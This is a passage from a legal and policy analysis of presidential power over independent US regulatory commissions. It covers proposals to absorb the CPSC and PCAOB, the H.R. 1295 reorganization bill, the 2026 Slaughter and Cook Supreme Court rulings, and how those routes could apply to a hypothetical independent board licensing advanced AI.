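The administration acted more slowly on the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which sets and enforces safety standards for products such as toys and appliances. Foley's *Leaked Budget Proposal Suggests Major Restructuring of Federal Health and Safety Agencies* (2025) reports that the press obtained a draft budget request in April 2025, and that the official request of May 30 confirmed a plan to move the commission into the Department of Health and Human Services. An assistant secretary would replace the commissioners.

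The proposal would fully absorb the CPSC, as happened to the coal commission in 1939. According to Consumer Reports' *CPSC Budget Request Would Eliminate Agency, Jeopardize Public Safety*, it would cut the budget from $151 million to $135 million and the staff from 534 full-time positions to 459.

In a budget request written under its acting chair, Peter Feldman, the Consumer Product Safety Commission urged Congress to approve the transfer, which would abolish the commission. It acknowledged that this would take authorizing legislation, as Bicycle Retailer's *CPSC proposes reorganization, budget reduction, and staff cuts* (2025) reported. The National Consumers League opposed the transfer, and its *NCL blasts proposal to eradicate the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC)* also argued that no executive authority could transfer the commission's safety standards and enforcement record to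 a new agency. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law.

The same budget request proposed to eliminate the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and whose members are protected from removal by statute. According to Mondaq's *President's FY 2026 Budget Requests Would Eliminate CSB, Reorganize CPSC*, the administration argued that the board duplicated work that the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety agency could do, and that it recommended policies it had no authority to enforce. The second is an odd reason to abolish an accident investigator, since an agency that writes rules may be reluctant to find that its own rules caused an explosion. Refusing to fund the board would stop its investigations without repealing the law that created it.

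Congress came closer to merging the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of publicly traded companies, into the SEC. The PCAOB is legally a private corporation, and the SEC oversees it and appoints its members. A provision by Representative Bill Huizenga would have closed the board and given its work to the SEC within a year. The work would have stayed with an independent body rather than moving to a cabinet department.

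House Republicans put the provision in their 2025 budget reconciliation bill, which passed the House 215 to 214 on May 22, as TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025) recounts. The Senate can pass a reconciliation bill with a simple majority. But under its Byrd Rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not mainly concern the budget, and keeping it then takes 60 votes.

Senate Republicans said the merger would save $771 million over ten years, according to The Trusted Professional. A group of academics and former board members replied in the CFA Institute's *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025) that the provision broke several parts of the Byrd Rule. They pointed out that the board is funded by fees from companies and brokers, which by law are not public money. On June 19 the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the Byrd Rule applied, and the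 provision came out of the bill, according to Flook's *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*.

Congress had kept the PCAOB's money out of the federal budget to protect the board from yearly fights over appropriations. That probably also helped keep a provision abolishing the board out of a budget bill. It gave the board less protection against the SEC, which could still replace its members.

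The Supreme Court's decision of June 2026 has not led to an obvious rush to absorb commissions, perhaps because a president who can dismiss a commission's members has less need to absorb it. The closest proposal since then is a House Republican bill to abolish a council that has no regulatory role. Federal inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, use the council to coordinate their work and investigate complaints against each other. The bill's supporters cited government auditors' finding that the council often failed to meet requirements in those investigations, according to *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026).

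### What H.R. 1295 would allow

On February 13, 2025, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14210, Representative James Comer of Kentucky introduced a bill to restore the president's reorganization authority. The bill, H.R. 1295, would revive the 1984 approval procedure and lift some limits on what a plan may contain, including the one that protects independent regulatory agencies. The table compares the expired statute with the *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* (2025) as a House committee reported it on January 27, 2026.

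| What a plan might do | Expired statute | H.R. 1295 as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abolish or transfer an independent regulatory agency, or merge two of them | Barred | Allowed |
| Abolish, transfer or merge cabinet departments | Barred | Allowed |
| Abolish an enforcement function or a program created by statute | Barred | Allowed |
| Give an agency a function that no law authorizes | Barred | Barred |
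| Lengthen an official's term | Barred | Barred |
| Increase total federal staff or spending | Allowed | Barred |
| Last day to send a plan to Congress | December 31, 1984 | December 31, 2026 |

Under the bill, the president could submit the CPSC proposal to Congress as a plan to abolish the commission and transfer all its functions to the secretary of health and human services. The new assistant secretary would be inside an existing department. The administration could cite $16 million less in spending and 75 fewer positions as evidence that the plan met the new limit on growth. Members of Congress could not amend the plan to keep the partisan cap or the commissioners' fixed terms.

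A plan like this would avoid the obstacle that stopped the PCAOB merger, because the Byrd Rule applies only to reconciliation bills. But a plan probably could not apply to the PCAOB itself. The bill covers agencies, independent establishments and corporations that the United States wholly owns, and Congress set up the PCAOB as a private corporation.

The power to abolish enforcement functions may matter even more than the power to transfer commissions. With it, a president could propose to leave the FTC and its five members in place but end their authority to act against unfair business practices, even though those practices would remain illegal.

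The bill's new purposes include reducing the number of federal employees and eliminating "unnecessary and burdensome" regulations, but the section on what a plan may contain still covers only transfers, mergers, abolitions and delegations. A plan therefore probably could not rewrite a safety standard for cribs, although it could abolish the function of enforcing one.

The limit on growth would be hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service points out that the bill does not define a net increase, set a baseline date or specify who decides whether one has occurred. The president might promise savings while the Congressional Budget Office predicted higher costs. If both houses passed the approval resolution anyway, it would become law, and a court would probably treat the later law as settling the matter.

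Requiring Congress to approve each plan also makes these powers easier to defend in court. In 1984 a federal judge in Indiana upheld the 1977 act partly because it did not let the president create or abolish substantive powers. H.R. 1295 would let plans abolish them, but only after both houses had passed a resolution approving the plan and the president had signed it. Without that vote, the bill would raise serious questions about how much lawmaking Congress can hand to the president.

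### Creating new agencies under the bill

The Congressional Research Service says H.R. 1295 would permit, among other things, the creation of a new cabinet department. The bill deletes the paragraph that forbids this, but the text of another paragraph suggests it would still not be allowed.

The expired statute also requires any "new agency" created by plan to be part of an existing department or independent agency. H.R. 1295 would keep this rule but change "new agency" to "new executive department", and it redefines "executive department" to mean any department, agency or independent establishment. Read literally, the rule would then prohibit a plan from creating any free-standing body, even a cabinet department.

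The literal reading seems more likely to hold up in court. The looser reading has some support, because deleting a ban on new departments achieves little if another paragraph has the same effect. But the deleted paragraph also protected existing departments and commissions, and the drafters may have removed it to end that protection without noticing the other paragraph. Members of Congress could remove the doubt with a one-line amendment.

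A president might get around the limit by renaming a department. President Carter wanted to create a Department of Natural Resources by renaming the Interior Department and moving the Forest Service and other agencies into it. Congress responded by banning renaming in 1984, and H.R. 1295 would lift that ban.

No such method would produce a new independent commission. A plan could merge the CPSC into the existing FTC, but it could not replace both with a new commission outside the departments. It could create a new commission inside a department, as Plan 21 of 1950 did for maritime regulation. Under the literal reading, presidents could use plans to reduce the number of free-standing commissions but not to increase it.

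### The arguments over H.R. 1295

Comer's bill has 19 cosponsors, all Republicans. Its stated purposes, which include ending operations that are "unnecessary for the execution of constitutional duties", suggest that they want a smaller government as well as a better organized one. Earlier versions of the reorganization law aimed to save money and remove overlap, but none set out to reduce the number of employees.

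The usual case for reorganization authority is less partisan. President Obama made it in 2012, when he complained that congressional committees protect their turf and that lobbyists defend arrangements only they understand. This reasonably explains why agencies with overlapping work survive for decades. It applies less well to commissions, because Congress deliberately separated them from the president. A Senate committee that supported the 1977 ban wrote that any abolition of such agencies should happen "by regular legislation".

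Gerald Connolly of Virginia, then the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, opposed the bill when the committee voted on it in March 2025. Connolly (2025) argued that by proposing it, Republicans had admitted Trump had no legal authority to "delete" agencies. He also said Congress would never approve such unpopular cuts through its normal process.

Connolly was right that a president who could already abolish agencies would hardly need the bill. But it doesn't follow that every layoff under Executive Order 14210 was unlawful, and the administration's lawyers never conceded that. The bill also wouldn't let a president avoid Congress entirely, since every plan would depend on future legislation, as the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 1295, Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* notes. It would remove the amendments, the long committee work and the filibuster, which are how a minority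 usually gets concessions. Losing them would matter significantly for a commission designed with seats for both parties.

Another problem is that the power is temporary. The Congressional Research Service observes that once the authority expired, only new laws could readjust the government. A president's plan to absorb a commission would need 50 votes in the Senate, but a successor who wanted to restore the commission after the deadline would ordinarily need 60.

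### Earlier attempts at renewal, and the deadline

Presidents have asked Congress for this power many times since 1984. Reagan's budgets for fiscal years 1986 to 1988 proposed a renewal, but a Senate hearing in 1986 did not lead to one. The table summarizes the later bills, based on the Congressional Research Service's account.

| Year | What the bill offered the president | Protection for independent regulatory agencies | Result |
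| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | Permanent authority, limited to intelligence agencies | Removed, along with all other limits | Passed the House; dropped in negotiations with the Senate |
| 2012 | Two years, for plans that would cut costs or the number of agencies | Kept | A Senate hearing, but no vote |
| 2018 | Two years, on similar terms | Kept | Approved by a Senate committee; no floor vote |
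| 2025 | Authority until the end of 2026 | Removed | Approved by a House committee |

George W. Bush had asked for broad reorganization authority after the attacks of September 11, 2001. At a House hearing in 2003, two federal employee unions objected that a fast vote would leave the people affected no time to work out their differences. The House attached a narrower version to the intelligence reform bill of 2004. That version removed the protection for commissions, but this had little practical effect because a plan could cover only intelligence agencies.

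Obama wanted to combine six trade and business agencies, including the main functions of the Commerce Department. Susan Collins, the senior Republican on the Senate committee that considered his bill, replied that Congress had recently created the Department of Homeland Security and reorganized the intelligence agencies without any special procedure. An administration witness answered that Congress had acted only because of a crisis. Both points seem fair, but the exchange gave senators little reason to hurry.

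The Senate bill of 2018 won support from both parties in committee after senators agreed to amend it. A plan would have needed 60 votes in the Senate unless at least five members of each party sponsored it. The amended bill would also have required the president to explain to Congress the legal basis for any reorganization carried out without a plan. That rule would have applied to many of the changes made since 2025. Trump's budget office welcomed the bill, although Trump himself does not seem to have asked for the power publicly.

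H.R. 1295 has no comparable concession to the minority party. The House Oversight Committee approved it by 23 votes to 20 on March 25, 2025, and formally reported it ten months later. As of June 2026, its latest recorded action was its placement that January on the list of bills awaiting a House vote, according to WTFVote's *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025*. The Senate companion, S. 583, was introduced the same day as the House bill and went to committee.

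Neither bill can use the fast procedure it would create, so opponents can filibuster it in the Senate. Under the reported text, the president would also have to send any plan by December 31, 2026, while both houses were in session, and unfinished resolutions expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Even if Congress passed H.R. 1295 this month, it would be almost as useless to Trump as the 1984 law was to Reagan unless members also extended the deadline.

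## June 2026: The Supreme Court ends removal protection for most commissions

While H.R. 1295 waited for a vote, President Trump took control of many commissions by dismissing their members. By the summer of 2026 he had dismissed dozens of officials whom Congress had protected from removal without cause, and members of at least eight agencies had sued, according to the Congressional Research Service.

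The decisive case came from the FTC, which had three Democrats and two Republicans when Trump took office in January 2025. He named a new chair on his first day, and the previous one, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as former chairs usually do. That left two members from each party. Trump could have gained a majority by waiting for the Senate to confirm Khan's successor, but in March he dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, whom he had nominated in 2018. He told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct.

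Both sued, but Bedoya later resigned, so the case continued with Slaughter alone. A district judge ordered her reinstatement. The appeals court in Washington left that order in force because the Supreme Court had decided the same question about the same commission in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. The Supreme Court then suspended the order and took the case.

### The argument from Article II

On June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the removal protection for FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for them, began with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president.

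Roberts argued that the framers deliberately chose a single president. Most state governors in the 1780s could act only with the consent of a council, which the framers thought made governors weak and let everyone avoid blame. The framers knew a president would need officers to help carry out the laws, but those officers would be using the president's power. If they could use it against the president's wishes, Roberts reasoned, one person would no longer be in charge, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will.

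He found support in the first Congress. In 1789 a House bill to create a secretary of foreign affairs included the words "to be removable by the President". Members deleted those words because they seemed to grant a power that the president already had. They substituted a clause that assumed the power existed, and Congress did the same for the departments of War and the Treasury.

Roberts then found support in *Myers* (1926), and he thought later cases had left little of *Humphrey's Executor*. In 1988 the Court had acknowledged that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2010 and 2020 it had refused to extend *Humphrey's Executor* to new kinds of agencies. Roberts accepted that Congress could still protect the members of a body that used no executive power. Beyond that, he wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

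The FTC was nowhere near that exception. It enforces about 80 statutes, and Roberts identified three powers that made it executive:

- It issues binding rules, for example on which business practices are unfair or deceptive.
- It investigates companies and decides cases against them itself.
- It sues in federal court and chooses which remedies to seek. In 2025 one of its cases ended in a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon.

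A commission with any one of these powers would probably now lose its removal protection. Most regulatory commissions have at least two.

Roberts called the commissions a "headless fourth branch", the Brownlow Committee's phrase from 1937, and Justice Neil Gorsuch quoted the committee directly in a separate opinion. But their position is stricter than the committee's. Roberts classed deciding cases inside an agency as executive work, so the committee's plan for an independent judicial section might now be unconstitutional.

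Slaughter's side also relied on long practice, since Congress had been creating protected commissions since 1887 and presidents had signed the laws. Roberts answered with *INS v. Chadha*, the case that ended Congress's veto over reorganization plans. The Court struck down legislative vetoes in that case even though Congress had enacted nearly 300 of them over fifty years.

### Officials the ruling may not reach

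In Part III–B of the opinion, which Justice Clarence Thomas did not join, Roberts listed questions he was not deciding. He noted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" might only assist Congress and so might not be executive. He also left open the questions of the Federal Reserve and of courts such as the Tax Court, whose judges lack the life tenure that Article III of the Constitution gives ordinary federal judges.

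It is uncertain whether the ruling covers agencies such as the Chemical Safety Board. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent, listed the board among the agencies the ruling could transform. But the board mainly investigates accidents and recommends changes it cannot enforce, so its members have a better argument than most for keeping their protection.

### Severability and Gorsuch's warning

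Sotomayor objected that Congress would never have created the FTC without independence. Roberts replied in a footnote that this matters, if at all, only to severability. In earlier cases the Court had struck out the invalid removal rule and kept the agency, and Sotomayor had agreed with that approach in 2020. The test he quoted is whether Congress would have preferred no agency to one whose members the president can dismiss at will. He left that question for a case in which someone raises it.

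A company fighting a commission's order might now argue that without removal protection the commission's powers should fall too, much as the Second Circuit held in 1984 that the 1977 reorganization act could not survive without its legislative veto. The historical evidence for this argument is strongest for the FTC. Sotomayor quoted Robert Cushman, who had written the Brownlow Committee's study of the commissions and later found that nobody had proposed the FTC "unless it be independent". But the FTC's statute has a separability clause. Agencies without one are more vulnerable to the argument, though a broad win for the company is unlikely because the Court tends to preserve agencies.

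Sotomayor suggested the opposite remedy. If the FTC had acquired too much power since 1935, the Court could strike down the added powers, such as the power to seek civil penalties, and keep the removal protection. In 2021 the Court had cured a different constitutional defect by changing what certain officers could do. Sotomayor's remedy would not have satisfied Roberts, who thought the FTC was already using executive power in 1935. On his theory, the Court could have kept the commissioners' protection only by removing most of their functions.

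Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. Congress gave commissions wide power to make rules and judge cases, perhaps because it believed presidents would not control them. Those powers remain, he wrote, but "have just been reassigned to the President". He was especially concerned about their combined effect. A company the White House disliked might survive an FCC investigation, then face an FTC rule against its usual business practices and a prosecution for a new offense defined by the SEC.

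Congress could take the powers back, but a president would probably veto the bill, so undoing a grant that once needed a simple majority might take two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch therefore wants the courts to limit how much lawmaking Congress can delegate and to send more disputes to independent judges and juries. If his colleagues follow him, commissions would lose power without becoming more independent.

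### The dissent and the replies to it

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, pointed out that the Constitution mentions removal only when it deals with impeachment, which is a power of Congress. During the debate over ratification, Alexander Hamilton wrote that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. Roberts replied that "displace" may have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton was describing removal as part of the president's executive power.

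They also disagreed about what the House had settled in 1789. Sotomayor thought members had decided only that the president could dismiss officers without the Senate, leaving open whether Congress could limit the reasons for dismissal. Roberts thought the first point settled the second, because Congress cannot restrict a power that comes from the Constitution. James Madison had made the same argument in the debate, which supports Roberts's reading. But the bills concerned the heads of three departments, so they are weaker evidence about a commission that regulates private business.

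Sotomayor cited the Sinking Fund Commission, which managed part of the national debt from 1790, as an early example of a more independent body. Its members included the vice president and the chief justice, whom the president could not dismiss from office. Roberts answered that the president could still have removed them from the commission, where the other members were cabinet secretaries.

The dissent is most convincing on precedent. Within weeks of *Humphrey's Executor*, the House rewrote the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) to include the protection that the Court had just approved. Congress went on to create dozens of agencies with the same protection. Roberts replied that Congress had no legitimate interest in keeping power taken from the president. He added, quoting an article that Kagan wrote as a professor, that officials shielded from the president tend to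 depend more on Congress. But his first argument assumes that *Humphrey's Executor* was wrong. As Sotomayor observed, respecting precedent means that a court sometimes keeps a decision its current members think was mistaken.

Roberts had a better argument about limits. Slaughter's lawyers proposed that courts accept any "reasonable" restriction on removal, and Roberts asked what would then stop Congress from protecting the head of the Department of Commerce. Sotomayor answered that Congress had not tried this in ninety years, and that courts could intervene if a law prevented presidents from doing their job.

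The limit of his rule is also unclear. Many lower-ranking officers and civil servants use some executive power, and the majority did not explain whether Congress can still protect them from removal. The Congressional Research Service expects new disputes over the judges who hear cases inside agencies and over civil service job protections.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the justices ruled on Trump's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 William Pulte, the head of a federal housing agency, accused Cook of claiming two homes as her main residence in 2021 to get better loans. Less than half an hour after Pulte made the accusation public, Trump posted on social media that she should resign. He sent her a dismissal letter on August 25.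 No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history.

Cook sued, and a district judge let her stay in office during the case. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices left that order in force. Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by Kavanaugh and the three justices who had dissented in *Slaughter*.

The government argued that courts could not review a president's decision that cause existed. Roberts rejected this, and also rejected the idea that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness is enough. The cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Courts should ask whether the stated cause really shows unfitness or is an excuse to install someone more agreeable.

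The president must also follow a fair procedure before making a final decision. Roberts required an explanation of the evidence, a way for the governor to respond, and a deadline for the response. An exchange of letters would be enough, but a post saying that Cook "must resign, now!!!" was not. He took the procedural requirement from cases of 1901 and 1903 that called notice and a hearing "essential" for officers with fixed terms.

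The majority did not decide whether the accusation was true or whether it would be sufficient cause. Trump may try again with proper notice, and Cook could then challenge the new dismissal. If a court thinks she is likely to win, it can keep her in office during the lawsuit. Otherwise, a governor could be unable to vote for years while the case continues, and then win only back pay.

The government had not asked the Court to strike down the Federal Reserve governors' removal protection, but Thomas argued that it was unconstitutional. Roberts answered him with the history of early American banking. Congress chartered the first Bank of the United States in 1791 under private directors. Hamilton had warned that if the government ran the bank, people would suspect it of using the bank for its short-term needs. The president appointed only five of the 25 directors of the second bank, chartered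 in 1816. Roberts concluded that the founders wanted to keep monetary policy free from political interference, and that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition.

### Whether the exception has a principle

Thomas replied that the early banks were private businesses with no governmental power, while the Federal Reserve Board writes binding rules and imposes penalties. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who also dissented, asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it.

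*The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule*, an essay Just Security published shortly after the rulings, argues that Roberts compared the early banks with the wrong part of the Federal Reserve. Their closest modern equivalents are the twelve regional Reserve Banks, which are privately owned. The board in Washington regulates banks and cannot lend money itself. In 1791 the secretary of the treasury, whom the president could dismiss, had some power to check on the national bank. On that comparison, history would count against protecting the governors from removal.

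The essay also asks why monetary policy should be special. If the principle is that some work needs distance from party politics, it could apply equally to competition policy or broadcasting, and the FTC should have kept its protection. Roberts did not explain why his principle covers only monetary policy. Kavanaugh was more open about the practical reason, writing that doubt about the Federal Reserve's independence could cause turmoil in the world economy. That worry is sensible, but it does not show that the Fed's governors use a different kind of power from other commissioners.

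The limits of the exception are also unclear. In a footnote, Roberts approved the Federal Reserve's existing powers but warned that Congress might not be able to add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Just Security expects companies to use this warning in court to challenge Federal Reserve rules that have little to do with interest rates.

Only Roberts and Kavanaugh joined both majorities. Three of the five votes for Cook came from justices who would also protect FTC commissioners, so a change in the Court's membership could widen the exception or end it. The exception seems fairly safe for now, because Thomas was the only justice to call the governors' protection unconstitutional. Justices Samuel Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett wanted to leave the question undecided.

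The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the rule that presidents can dismiss high-level executive officers at will. It suggests that members of other agencies may need to find a similar body from the founding era to claim an exception of their own. Few modern regulators have a precedent comparable to the national banks.

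### Dismissals that stopped a commission's work

Some of the 2025 dismissals left commissions unable to act. The NLRB has five seats and by law needs three members to decide cases. Trump's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025 left it with two. A judge reinstated her in March, and over the next five weeks higher courts removed her, restored her and removed her again, so the board repeatedly lost and regained its quorum.

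In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out while her case continued, partly to avoid "the disruptive effect of the repeated removal and reinstatement of officials". The board's staff could still investigate complaints, but the board could not issue final decisions until the Senate confirmed new members in December. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump dismissed two Democrats, and did not regain it until October.

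The FTC, which sets its own quorum, kept working, though it had only two commissioners when the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026. A strict quorum helps a president who wants a commission to do nothing, but hinders one who wants new decisions, including the repeal of old rules, which also requires a vote.

### After the rulings

Trump had already dismissed so many commissioners that the rulings of June 2026 probably did more to defeat existing lawsuits than to prompt new dismissals. The Court has not approved every removal, however. By July 6 it had refused, without ruling on the merits, to suspend an order keeping Shira Perlmutter in office as register of copyrights while she challenges her dismissal.

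Congress does not appear to have passed a law in response. The Congressional Research Service suggests that, besides restructuring the commissions, Congress could require more votes for a commission to act. The Senate already has some influence because it can refuse to confirm the president's nominees to replace removed commissioners.

### What an ordinary commission keeps

The table shows how the other features of a typical commission work when the president can dismiss its members.

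| Feature | Legal position after June 2026 | What a president can do about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate legal existence | Only a law can abolish the commission or transfer its powers | Choose the members who run it |
| Decisions by vote | Still required | Dismiss members who vote the wrong way |
| Fixed terms | Still the longest a member may serve without reappointment | Dismiss a member early |
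| Statutory quorum | Still required | Stop the commission by dismissing enough members |
| Partisan cap | In force, but not tested in the Supreme Court | Dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty |

In *Cook*, the Supreme Court called the term of an officer without removal protection "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor". Such an officer also has no right to the notice and hearing that the Court required for Cook.

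Partisan caps may also be challenged. In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote that Congress may not "saddle" presidents with people they cannot work with. A president could argue that a cap does something similar by excluding preferred candidates. But a cap restricts appointments rather than removals, and the Constitution already gives the Senate a share in appointments. In 1993 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to decide a challenge to the Federal Election Commission's cap, partly because nobody could tell whether the law had changed the president's choices. The Supreme Court has not approved the caps, and they remain valid mostly because no court has struck them down.

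The voting requirement still has some value, because a president who wants an unpopular order must find enough commissioners willing to sign it, and dismissing those who refuse attracts attention. Sotomayor warned, however, that a president could dismiss every member except the chair, who might still be a quorum at the FTC.

### Does a president still need absorption?

In the 1930s, a president could avoid removal protection by absorbing a commission, as Roosevelt did with the Shipping Board. At most commissions, absorption no longer has that advantage because the president can replace the members directly.

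But replacing members takes longer than replacing a secretary. When a cabinet post falls vacant, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act usually lets the president appoint an acting secretary at once. The act does not apply to the members of independent commissions. Suppose a five-member board has a quorum of three, and three members refuse to repeal a safety rule. If the president dismisses them, the two who remain cannot repeal it until the Senate confirms a replacement. If the board's powers belonged to the secretary of commerce, an acting secretary could begin the repeal the next day.

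Trump's treatment of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) also suggests that dismissing commissioners is not a complete substitute for absorbing their commission. In May 2025 he dismissed the CPSC's three Democratic members, and in July the Supreme Court let him keep them out during their lawsuit. But his administration had also asked Congress in May to absorb the commission into a department. Besides saving money, absorption would leave no commission for a later president to fill with different people.

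The old reason for absorption still applies to the Federal Reserve, because a president cannot dismiss its governors over policy. Congress could transfer their supervision of banks to the secretary of the treasury, whom the president can dismiss. *Cook* would not obviously prevent this, since Roberts based the governors' protection on their role in monetary policy, and they would still set interest rates.

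## How each route would work against an AGI board

In December 2026 no independent federal board oversees advanced AI, and none of the leading proposals in Congress would create one. The White House runs the main federal effort through a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chair of the FTC lead the task force. The FTC's chair is therefore helping to run a White House project, although Congress designed the commission to act without presidential direction.

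The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers to assess AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force works mainly through voluntary pledges. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire an outside safety auditor by December 31, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The task force's chair may also let the industry set up its own standards body, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

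The Department of Commerce has a testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which answers to the secretary.

### What Congress has before it

Three bills are the most serious attempts to regulate the most capable models. All three would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The table compares them with three other proposals.

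| Proposal | Who would regulate | Main powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | New regulator in Commerce | Outside organizations evaluate models; the government can block dangerous ones |
| SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft | New regulator in Commerce | Government evaluators work inside companies; CAISI can limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | New regulator in Commerce | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
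| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce | The department can ask a court to block a model |
| Sanders–Casar bill | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Ban on superintelligence; approval before deployment of other advanced systems |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Commerce's standards agency writes the standards | Independent audit before release |

The Sanders–Casar bill would create a new cabinet department, but Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces "long odds". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes a framework that asks for independent auditors but not an independent regulator.

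A president would not need to absorb any of these regulators, because they would start under a secretary whom the president can dismiss. Congress would place them in a department from the start, whereas Roosevelt moved the Shipping Board into one by order.

Politico published Anthropic's privately circulated draft bill on October 16. The draft would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reads this as an attempt by a company the executive branch has targeted to protect itself.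 The court would protect a company from a president who wanted to block its model for bad reasons, but it could not stop a president from letting a dangerous model go ahead, because only the department could bring the case.

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Cass Sunstein (2026), a law professor who once headed the White House office that reviews rules, proposes something closer to an AGI board. His commission, ideally of five members, could investigate companies, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. He sees a good argument for making it independent, to reduce political pressure, but considers it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress could do this after the Supreme Court's ruling in June. A president could instead promise publicly to dismiss members only for cause, but nobody could enforce the promise, as Sunstein admits, and it would not bind the next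 president.

Zoë Baird, a former Justice Department nominee, proposes a different kind of commission in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird 2026). A bipartisan group, like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September 11, would work out what the government should do. It would advise Congress but would not regulate anyone.

### A test case

Suppose Congress creates an independent board anyway. It has five members with staggered seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The president may remove them only for cause. The board licenses large training runs (the computing work that produces a new model), can order a company to halt one, and publishes its findings. This is stricter than the MONITOR Act, which would require approval only before release.

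The outcome also depends on details that Congress might treat as routine. This section assumes that the board is outside every department, needs three members to act, and depends on yearly appropriations. It also assumes that the president picks the chair from among the members and that the statute does not mention White House review.

Sunstein discusses only whether Congress could protect the members from removal. Any account of how the other routes would apply to an AI regulator is an inference from what happened to other commissions.

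### Dismissing members

A president could dismiss all five members in a day without anyone's consent. *Trump v. Slaughter* covers this almost directly. The Supreme Court explained that the FTC was executive partly because it could make a company comply with an order, under threat of financial penalties, before the case reached a court. An order to halt a training run would work the same way.

The Court did not list licensing among the three powers, but a board that licenses training runs applies a statute to particular companies, so licensing would probably count as executive too. The power to publish findings is more like the investigating and informing that the Court set aside, but that would not help a board that also issues halt orders. The Federal Reserve's exception does not seem to fit either, since an AI regulator has no predecessor from the founding era.

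A developer refused a license might argue that the licensing power should be struck down along with the members' protection. This argument would probably be weaker than it is for older commissions. A Congress that created the board after June 2026 would have known the protection was likely to be void, so it could hardly have made the whole law depend on it.

Dismissing the board's members would also give the president the board's powers, which was Justice Gorsuch's worry about commissions in general. A president who controlled the board could refuse licenses to companies that had criticized the administration and grant them quickly to its allies. The companies refused licenses might reasonably prefer to have no board.

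### Leaving the board without a quorum

A president could leave the board unable to act by dismissing three members. The board could not decide anything until the Senate confirmed at least one new member. The National Labor Relations Board lacked a quorum for most of 2025, and a company could train and release a new model in a gap that long.

An inactive board stops every new training run, including those the president supports, if companies need a license before they start, but it stops none if they may start unless the board objects.

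The test board uses the first rule, so a president who wanted faster development would benefit from the lost quorum only if the Justice Department ignored companies that trained without a license. A court probably could not force the department to act. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court repeated that the executive decides "how aggressively to pursue legal actions" against people who break the law. A later administration might still enforce the license requirement against those companies.

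Existing halt orders would normally stay in force, since lifting one takes a vote. If the two remaining members tried to lift one, a court could void their decision.

### Choosing the chair

The president can name a new chair with one signature, as long as some member is willing to serve. At the test board, the chair would probably run the staff and decide which models to examine first. The other members would keep their votes but lose much of their influence over what came to a vote.

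A chair can also put pressure on companies without a vote. Gorsuch gave the example of the FCC chair, who objected to a television host's remarks in September 2025 and suggested that there would be "additional work" for the agency if broadcasters did not act. An AI company waiting for a license would take a hint like that seriously, and a court would have no order to review.

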